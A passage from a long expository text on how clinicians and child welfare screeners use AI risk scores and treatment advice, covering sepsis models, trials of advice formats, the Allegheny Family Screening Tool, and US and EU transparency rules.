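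Neither explanations nor phone calls help a patient whom the model misses, because both follow an alert. The first Epic model gave no alert for about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Clinicians who have come to trust a system may be reassured when it gives no alert, and the hospital will learn how often that is a mistake only if it reviews all its sepsis cases, including those that never set off an alert.

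## Treatment advice for complex sepsis cases

A sepsis alert prompts a doctor to examine a patient. If she diagnoses sepsis, she has to decide how to treat it, and bad advice at that point can directly harm the patient. Antibiotics treat the infection, but many patients also have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid, *vasopressors* (drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms.

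*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on cases where these risks conflict. One case was a real 87-year-old with pneumonia, called Esther Goldberg in the study. Her blood pressure had fallen from 101/53 to 84/45 in four hours, which is a reason to give fluid or a vasopressor. But she was already short of breath on pure oxygen and her X-ray was getting worse, so fluid might put her on a ventilator. She also had a new irregular heart rhythm, which a vasopressor might aggravate. The doctors who treated her instead gave her a diuretic, which removes fluid.

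Nobody could have told the doctors that day whether they were right. A patient may survive a poor decision or die after a good one, and her doctors make many other decisions before she leaves hospital. They also never see what would have happened under the other plan. Guidelines generally recommend fluid first and then vasopressors, but the doctor must decide the doses and timing for a patient like this.

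### Ranking treatments by what happened to similar patients

Sivaraman and colleagues used a model trained on the records of intensive care patients at a large American hospital. It divides each stay into four-hour periods. For each period, a neural network condenses the patient's history, vital signs, test results and earlier treatment into a list of numbers, so that similar patients get similar lists. The software then finds the 100 most similar cases among past patients who were about as ill, and sorts them by what doctors did next.

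The doctor has twelve possible plans: no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic, each combined with no vasopressor, one, or several. For each plan, the software calculates the in-hospital death rate among the similar patients who received it. It recommends the plan with the lowest rate.

Suppose that of the 100 similar patients, 40 received a little fluid and 25% of them died, 30 received one vasopressor and 30% died, and 30 received neither and 10% died. The model would recommend giving neither. But doctors may have withheld treatment from those 30 patients because they already looked better, in ways that nobody recorded. Their low death rate would then reflect their better prospects rather than a benefit of withholding treatment, much as intensive treatment made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data.

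The sickest patients receive different care for reasons that records capture only in part. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a core problem for models that learn treatment from records. The problem may explain some advice that doctors found strange. In an earlier study with the same model, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), many doctors disagreed when the model favoured giving neither fluid nor vasopressors to two patients with low blood pressure.

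### Testing the advice on past patients

Sivaraman and colleagues first estimated how well the advice would have worked for 6,928 patients whose records the model had not learned from. Those patients had received whatever their own doctors chose, so the researchers gave more weight to stays in which the doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended. The weight of a stay up to period *j* is

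$$\rho_j = \prod_{k=0}^{j} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_k \mid x_k)}$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the treatment the patient received in period *k*, and *x<sub>k</sub>* is her condition at the time. The numerator is the probability that the model would choose that treatment, and the denominator is the estimated probability that a doctor would. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, each period in which the patient received it roughly doubles the weight, and three such periods multiply it by about eight. A single period in which she received a different treatment brings the weight close to zero.

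Survival counted as +15 points and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ function during treatment. The table shows the estimated advantage of the model's advice over the doctors' choices. The last column compares each group of complex cases with all other patients.

| Patients | Number | Model's advantage (95% confidence interval) | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
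| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00, significant |
| Very different plausible treatments | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83, significant |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78, not significant |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14, not significant |

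The advice was better than the doctors' choices overall, but its advantage fell significantly on two of the four measures of complexity. Severe illness alone made almost no difference, which suggests that conflicting signs weaken the model's advice more than severity does. The drop is unfortunate because doctors can usually follow guidelines in simple cases and want help with the complicated ones. The estimates do not show that the advice was worse than the doctors' choices in any group, since all four intervals for complex cases include zero.

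The overall advantage is also less certain than its interval suggests. The weights come from the same records as the advice, so they cannot correct for anything missing from those records. If a doctor withheld fluid because a patient's hands had warmed up, but did not record the warming, the calculation would attribute the patient's survival to withholding fluid.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

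A model's advice reaches patients only through clinicians, who may accept, change, delay or ignore it. Zhao therefore argues that researchers have to test the clinician and the model together. In late 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues did this with 228 US critical care physicians, who each chose treatments for four to six complex cases, including Esther Goldberg's. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

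Five experienced intensive care doctors, who did not see the model's advice, had rated every possible plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating. These ratings are a reasonable substitute for a known right answer, but they would undervalue any model advice that was better than the experts realized.

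| Advice | Optimal choices | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format differed significantly from giving no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with 9.2 points more optimal choices (p = 0.077), and it did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid. The researchers had originally planned to compare the full 1-to-7 ratings instead of counting optimal choices. That analysis showed the same pattern, but the single recommendation's advantage over advice on what to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

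Physicians who saw one recommendation were right 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Physicians without advice were right 47.1% of the time, so 15.3 points of that 24.5-point gap reflect what physicians already knew. The advice can account for at most the other 9.2 points, which may be due to chance.

### Adjusting advice instead of accepting or rejecting it

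Sivaraman and colleagues argue that physicians turned poor recommendations into better plans by adjusting them. For example, a doctor told to give a litre of fluid and no vasopressor can give the fluid and add a vasopressor. Studies of reliance usually count each piece of advice as either followed or overridden, as in the earlier example of 100 cases, which leaves no category for this partial acceptance.

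To look for such adjustments, the researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan was *adjacent* to the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices by physicians with advice were adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% by physicians without advice. When it was good, the figures were 21.3% with advice and 48.7% without. The difference between these shifts was significant, so the physicians seem to have had some sense of when to depart from the recommendation.

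Some of the adjusted plans were ones the model could not have proposed. Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with a kidney infection, arrived in intensive care with a blood pressure of 71/53. The share of physicians who chose to give her fluid first, and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond, was 24 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without advice. None of the model's twelve plans makes the vasopressor depend on the response to fluid. Doctors often use a patient's response to decide what to do next, and one in the earlier study said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

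The evidence for helpful adjustment is still weak. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the rise from 25.5% to 38.8% was not significant by itself. They also did not record what physicians intended to do before seeing the advice, so a plan adjacent to the recommendation may have been the physician's original choice. Adjustment also helps only if the recommendation is nearly right, because moving towards a badly wrong one would make treatment worse. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away, so in these six cases the model's errors tended to be near misses.

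The single recommendation also led to some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

### Why more options did not help

Physicians who saw two or three options to consider moved towards the listed plans whether those were good or poor. The researchers had expected this less prescriptive advice to work better, because several options are more likely to include a good one and physicians who have to choose between them might think for themselves. The physicians' choices matched a listed option 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice. This share rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the options were good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when they were poor, and the difference between the two increases was not significant. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's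 ranked list of diagnoses likewise often followed its first choice when it was wrong.

Some physicians found the options confusing because they contradicted each other. One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians spent their effort making sense of the options, whereas a single recommendation let them think about the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about a case. Five of them had seen the single recommendation, which fits this explanation, but seven comments are too few to establish it.

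Listing options to avoid failed because physicians without advice chose those plans only about 10% of the time, so there was little for a warning to prevent. Some of the warnings were also wrong. When the model advised against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose a plan it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Earlier experiments with explanations

The trial varied the form of the advice, not explanations of the model, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have helped. Twenty-three participants asked for a causal explanation of why a treatment should work, and ten wanted to know which of the patient's features the model had used.

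Explanations are common in research on sepsis models. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found 64 studies that reported them, but few that showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do. The experiments on fluid and vasopressors are an exception. Several used the AI Clinician, a 2018 model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 dose combinations for each.

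Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for a series of patients. Seeing the AI's suggested doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients made without the suggestions. When doctors also saw an explanation listing the five most important features, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did.

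In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud about four patients. The clinicians saw one case without AI, one with only a recommendation, one with a feature attribution and one with a ranked chart of alternative treatments. The attribution raised their rating of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but they agreed with the recommendation about 42% of the time in all three AI formats. Without seeing it, they chose the same treatment 33% of the time.

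Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or decided for themselves, depending on the case. The other 12 negotiated, adopting parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. One followed a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Researchers later looked for this behaviour in the trial with 228 physicians. The 2023 study could not show whether negotiating improved treatment, because it had no expert ratings to compare the decisions with.

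The explanations in both 2023 experiments might have had only a small effect because they showed why the model had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended one treatment over another for that group. One clinician asked why low blood urea should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. The chart did not show why, and the clinician rejected the advice.

A list of a patient's unusual features did affect how doctors thought. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors training in intensive care saw various displays from the newer model. Sivaraman and colleagues observed no influence from a list of features that a patient shared with similar patients, which resembles a standard explanation. For one patient, the list of unusual features flagged a history of heart valve disease, but her recent heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further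 into the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid, although the model favoured giving none. The study did not measure whether that was the better decision.

Researchers have also tested whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing AI advice. The researchers had written the advice and made two of the six recommendations unsafe. Physicians said whether they would stop each treatment if a machine were about to give it. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

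Half of the physicians also provided usable eye-tracking data, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each of the four explanations on the screen, the averages were 94 and 75. This difference was not significant, but with only 19 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

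Studying the explanations more closely would not have helped much, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The physicians did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They probably recognised the dangerous doses from their own training, since the researchers had made them extreme. The experiment did not include doses that were only somewhat too high for a particular patient, which would be harder to recognise.

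## Risk scores in child welfare screening

Social workers who answer a child abuse hotline have to decide from callers' accounts and government records whether anyone should visit the family, whereas a doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient. Dismissing a true report may leave a child in danger, and investigating a false one can cause a family lasting distress. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Sibyl* that American agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018 and investigated 56% of them, but found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of the cases they investigated.

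Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a model for this decision, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. The tool gives staff a score without reasons, and the county has let outside researchers watch how staff use it.

### What the score predicts and who decides

State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The score matters for other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, where staff may choose whether to investigate. A call screener gathers information from the caller and the county's databases, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision.

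Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain that the first version of the tool made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the family's highest score. The screen did not show whether a 15, for example, meant that a baby was likely to enter foster care or that someone was likely to report her brother again.

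In late 2018 the county stopped predicting new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the remaining target as safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

Staff usually see the numerical score. If it is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, they see a "high-risk protocol" label instead, and the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, they see a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the decision to open a case or remove a child.

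### When the tool showed wrong scores

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made some database queries return zero, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have treated families with the same displayed score alike, even when their correct scores differed.

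Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Since investigators do not see the score, this is good evidence that the screeners had judged these families well.

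Staff resisted scores that were too high less than scores that were too low. Under the early version of the high-risk label, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of an error. Among reports with lower displayed scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high.

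These results show that decisions followed the correct information, but they do not necessarily show that staff noticed when a score was wrong. Staff could still open the family's intact records and might have reached the same decision without looking at the score. A wrong score computed from correct inputs would be harder to catch, because no accurate record would contradict it.

The scores also may not explain all of the change after the launch. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label, compared with 71% afterwards. But the later rate was about the same whether staff saw the label or the fault showed them a low score instead. Using the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family histories in general, or the reports about families affected by the fault may have been more alarming.

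De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation listing the tool's inputs might have helped someone spot the false zeros. But staff might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and missed more children at risk. Most of the staff's protection against the tool's errors came from having a second source of information and experience in reading it. The researchers wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

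### How staff guessed at the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the county's office. After about five years with the tool, most knew very little about how it worked. The county had published detailed documents about the model on its website, but deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

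The staff tried to work out the scoring themselves by betting on what score a family would get and by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what that person's record added. Some of their conclusions were right, such as that earlier reports raise the score, but others were wrong. Several believed that a larger family always scored higher, but the number of children lowered the score. One screener told the researchers that the current allegations had no effect, then added some to a case and watched the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

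Secrecy did not entirely prevent manipulation either. One participant avoided entering too many allegations when they might push the score up unfairly.

The staff also knew things that were missing from the model's data. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report adds to the history that the model counts. In one case a father's record seemed to have raised the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the data.

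A feature attribution would be useful in such cases. If the display showed that six earlier reports accounted for most of a high score, a screener who knew that the reports came from feuding parents could discount the score. Without that display, she has to guess whether they affected it. Rudin described the same difficulty for judges who use COMPAS. Staff asked for something similar, including a list of the three main influences on a score and a way to remove an item and see what changed.

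Staff sometimes followed the tool even when they did not trust it. An analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the high-risk label, and some supervisors and screeners said they had gone against their own judgement to avoid criticism. One screener could not recall the score ever changing a recommendation, but then changed one in front of the researchers, saying "I have to recommend it". The score in that case was high, but not high enough to trigger the label. An explanation is of little help to staff who already disagree with the score but follow it anyway.

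### Sibyl, a display designed with screeners

Few developers had asked child welfare workers what they needed. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had. Zytek and colleagues then worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. Teams there discussed each report for five to ten minutes. They spent much of that time weighing signs of danger, such as a very young child, against signs of protection, such as a mother who had kept a violent partner away.

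The Colorado model was a LASSO regression, a weighted sum that leaves out inputs that add little. Such models are interpretable in form, but the developers trained this one on 461 inputs, and nobody could read through it in the time available. Zytek and colleagues built Sibyl, a set of five displays to accompany the score. From interviews and a study with 13 screeners, they concluded that the most useful display was a feature attribution for the individual case.

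This choice makes sense because the display resembles the weighing that the teams already do and lets them compare the model's list with their own. But the resemblance could lead them to treat a factor that contributes to the score as a cause of danger, as some staff at the HIV clinic did with homelessness and transport. The researchers warn that explanations can create cognitive biases. Their evidence shows what screeners found useful, but not whether children were safer.

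Zytek and colleagues also matched each problem that users have with a model to possible remedies. They recommend explaining the individual prediction when users have difficulty reconciling a disagreement with the model. If the model predicts something irrelevant to the decision, their only remedy is to retrain it to predict something else.

### Removal as a stand-in for danger

Many of the Allegheny staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the score estimated the chance of removal from home within two years. A supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old reported only for missing school. The family's past contact with public services might produce a high score, but truancy did not put the teenager in immediate danger.

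The designers had chosen the longer period to add a consideration that staff might neglect. Some staff liked the idea but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with a judgement about today. Others thought long-term prediction was not their job. Explaining the score more fully would not settle this disagreement, because both sides could understand the model perfectly and still differ about when the county should step in.

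Another weakness of the target is that the agency helps to produce the outcome its model predicts. As one screener said, "we're the only ones that can remove the children", and investigating a family makes removal more likely. Suppose two groups of 100 children face the same danger, but caseworkers watch one group more closely and remove 12 of its children, compared with six from the other. A model trained on these removals would rate the first group twice as risky. If the caseworkers carried on as before, later removals would seem to confirm that rating.

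Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. Epic's first sepsis model partly predicted when doctors would start treatment, but researchers could test it against a definition of sepsis based on patients' records. Child welfare has no comparable test for most forms of neglect. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years". This overstates what the model can predict, since some harm never reaches a judge, and one judge may order a removal that another would refuse.

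### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff made the tool's decisions fairer or less fair to Black families. They compared actual decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical rule under which the county investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with corrected data from the county. The table gives its figures for the share of children whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated under the rule. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts of children with the mandatory label.

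| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Rule: score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rule: mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The racial gap in the staff's investigations was therefore much smaller than the tool alone would have produced. The exact reduction depends on a rule that the county never used. In the corrected data, the county would have investigated about 59% of these children under that rule, compared with 47% in practice. But the stricter rule would also have produced a larger gap than the staff's. The first two rows show that staff did about as well on this measure with the tool as they had before it.

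The researchers' interviews suggest that staff narrowed the gap by looking at the whole report and discounting parts of the record they considered out of date. In GroupLens' account of the study (2022), one worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A smaller gap is not automatically fairer, since children in one group may need more help. The comparison shows that staff discretion changed which families were investigated, but it does not show whether the right families were investigated.

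In the original analysis, the imaginary rule was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With corrected data, the rule was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because, when staff left alone a family that the rule would have investigated, nobody can observe whether a visit would have led to a removal.

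### Evaluations and present use

Later evaluations, which cover newer versions of the tool, are more favourable. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises a Stanford University team's comparison of about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Staff investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk families than before. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, and the gap in removals disappeared, although the summary marks neither change as statistically significant. The county had changed other policies at the same time, and the pandemic began partway through the second period.

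A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids some of these problems. The county's 2024 review reports that the tool halved the racial gap in investigations. In the trial, the racial gap in hospital stays for injuries, which the agency does not decide, also fell by 56%. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which access to a score reduced the excess of investigations among Black children with low scores. It suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

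*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a critical analysis of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union. The analysis found higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The first finding is compatible with the favourable evaluations, because the tool could have narrowed the racial gap in investigations without closing it.

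As of 2026, risk scores still seem to change few decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed extreme scores but ignored middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. The Allegheny staff had also found scores between 10 and 14 hard to use, although these scores often belong to the uncertain cases in which help would be most welcome.

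In October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use. In 2024, the county had planned to create a training module on how the tool works and to give screeners feedback on their overrides. It was also considering separate scores for different outcomes, which would address the complaint about what the tool predicts more directly than a list of reasons would. The county said it had yet to evaluate the tool's effect on child safety.

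### Slow feedback and the families' position

A screener would have to wait two years to see the outcome the score predicts. If the county leaves a family alone, it may hear of later harm only if someone makes another report. The clinicians who used TREWS learned from experience how far to trust it, but screeners cannot do this with the risk score. They learn instead to predict the score itself.

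The families are also in a weaker position than patients. A patient can question her doctor and usually refuse a treatment, whereas a family comes to the county's attention because someone else reported it. Investigators are not allowed to see the score, so they cannot explain it to the family. This rule protects the investigation from the model's influence, but Kawakami and colleagues found that it also prevented supervisors from explaining to caseworkers the reason for a visit that seemed unnecessary.

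The county's 2024 review describes discussion groups where 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and administrators discussed such tools. Most of their responses were negative. Participants feared bias and more surveillance, wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the money would do more good if given directly to families. The county replied that many of the concerns did not appear justified and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the concern about bias, but not to the question of who should decide how the county uses a family's records.

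## Laws that require professionals to be able to understand AI output

Allegheny County could decide how little to tell its screeners about the model. For some other professionals, legislators and regulators have tried to set a minimum for what they must be told. The United States has separate rules for medical devices and health record software, while the European Union has a single AI Act that covers medicine and many other fields. In early December 2026, the American disclosure rule for health record software was about to end, and most of the European duties had not yet begun.

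### An exemption for software that clinicians can check

American law normally treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, so its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

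- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports the decisions of health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

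The first condition excludes models that read chest X-rays or photographs of skin, however well their developers explain them. For other software, the last condition is important. To help developers meet it, the FDA recommends that they state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the clinical results. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too.

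One acceptable product in the guidance suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It compares the patient with similar people and warns the doctor if some days have no data. Another product, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, is not acceptable. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describe its purpose, users and outputs. But they do not adequately disclose its inputs, report details of the patients in the data such as ethnicity and breast density, or tell the doctor which key variables influenced a recommendation.

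An opaque model can therefore fail the test, but the exemption is not limited to interpretable models. The FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, which may be machine learning, in as much detail as the user needs. A developer might try to use feature attribution to supply the key variables. The guidance does not specify how to show that an attribution is faithful to the model, and two attribution methods can produce different key variables for the same patient.

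The last condition also depends on what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether people can use the information, but it does not ask for evidence that doctors reject wrong recommendations after reading it. Software could qualify even if most doctors ignored the information, the way clinicians using TREWS mostly ignored its stars.

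A black box that fails the test can still reach the market as a medical device. FDA oversight then makes up for the doctor's inability to check the software. This is reasonable, and it resembles London's argument that good evidence can replace understanding. The risk lies with exempt software, because no regulator has to review it before sale and the doctor may never check it.

### Urgent decisions and the revision of 2026

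The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the last condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, a term it uses for both following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice came. A sepsis model that raises no alert can lead to the second error. The guidance lists software that raises an alert for sepsis or stroke as a device.

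The FDA first took a firm position on the exemption in 2022. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute. An industry group petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The agency refused in January 2025, but Health Law Advisor points out that it loosened some of the same positions a year later. It published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that corrects a small inconsistency about urgent decisions.

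The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency still considers that a specific diagnosis or instruction goes beyond supporting a professional's decision. The trial of sepsis treatment advice gives some support for the more lenient policy, since physicians who saw one recommendation did no worse than those who saw several options.

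The leniency does not extend to urgent decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives examples. Software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart attacks and similar events can qualify for the leniency, but it remains under full oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An estimate of the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant can also qualify, but a prediction from near real-time measurements that prompts staff to escalate care immediately cannot.

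The guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. But to sell an urgent alert as exempt software, a developer would have to disagree openly with the regulator.

### Labels for predictive tools in health records

The second American set of rules concerns electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. In its final rule, ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support. Since January 2025, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. People often call this information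 a model card. It covers:

- who developed and funded the tool
- what it predicts, its intended use and the uses its developer advises against
- the data used to train and test it
- whether it uses demographic details, social circumstances or health assessments
- its known risks and limits
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must get this information in plain language, on screen or through a link. Developers must also apply risk management to their predictive tools.

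The card resembles Duke's one-page summary of its sepsis model, and neither explains a particular patient's score. The card might also fail to reveal a bad input. Antibiotic orders made the first Epic sepsis model look better than it was, and they are not among the inputs that HIMSS lists by name.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model card requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a comment letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC finalised its wider plans on 26 October 2026, removing 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026)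 confirms that the final rule still dropped the model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### Whether anyone reads the labels

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and supervise software.

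That reply is persuasive because the information on a card is the same for every patient, so a doctor who knows it has little reason to open the card again. How often clinicians open a card during care is therefore a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be whether hospitals that read the cards rejected or restricted more unsuitable tools. The cost argument is hard to judge because the estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, not only the cards.

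"Nonalgorithmic" raises the objection that many tools in health records are not subject to FDA device review, so only the rule against discrimination applies to them. This slightly overstates the gap, because developers who rely on the Cures Act exemption still have reason to disclose a tool's purpose, data and test results, as the FDA recommends. But the FDA's recommendations for exempt software do not cover who paid for the tool or, more seriously, how its developer will monitor it.

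Hospitals can still demand all 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they do so again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on this more easily than a small clinic, which will probably get whatever the developer chooses to publish.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as employment, education and the triage of emergency patients, and AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The Act calls an organisation that uses such a system a *deployer*.

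Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs.

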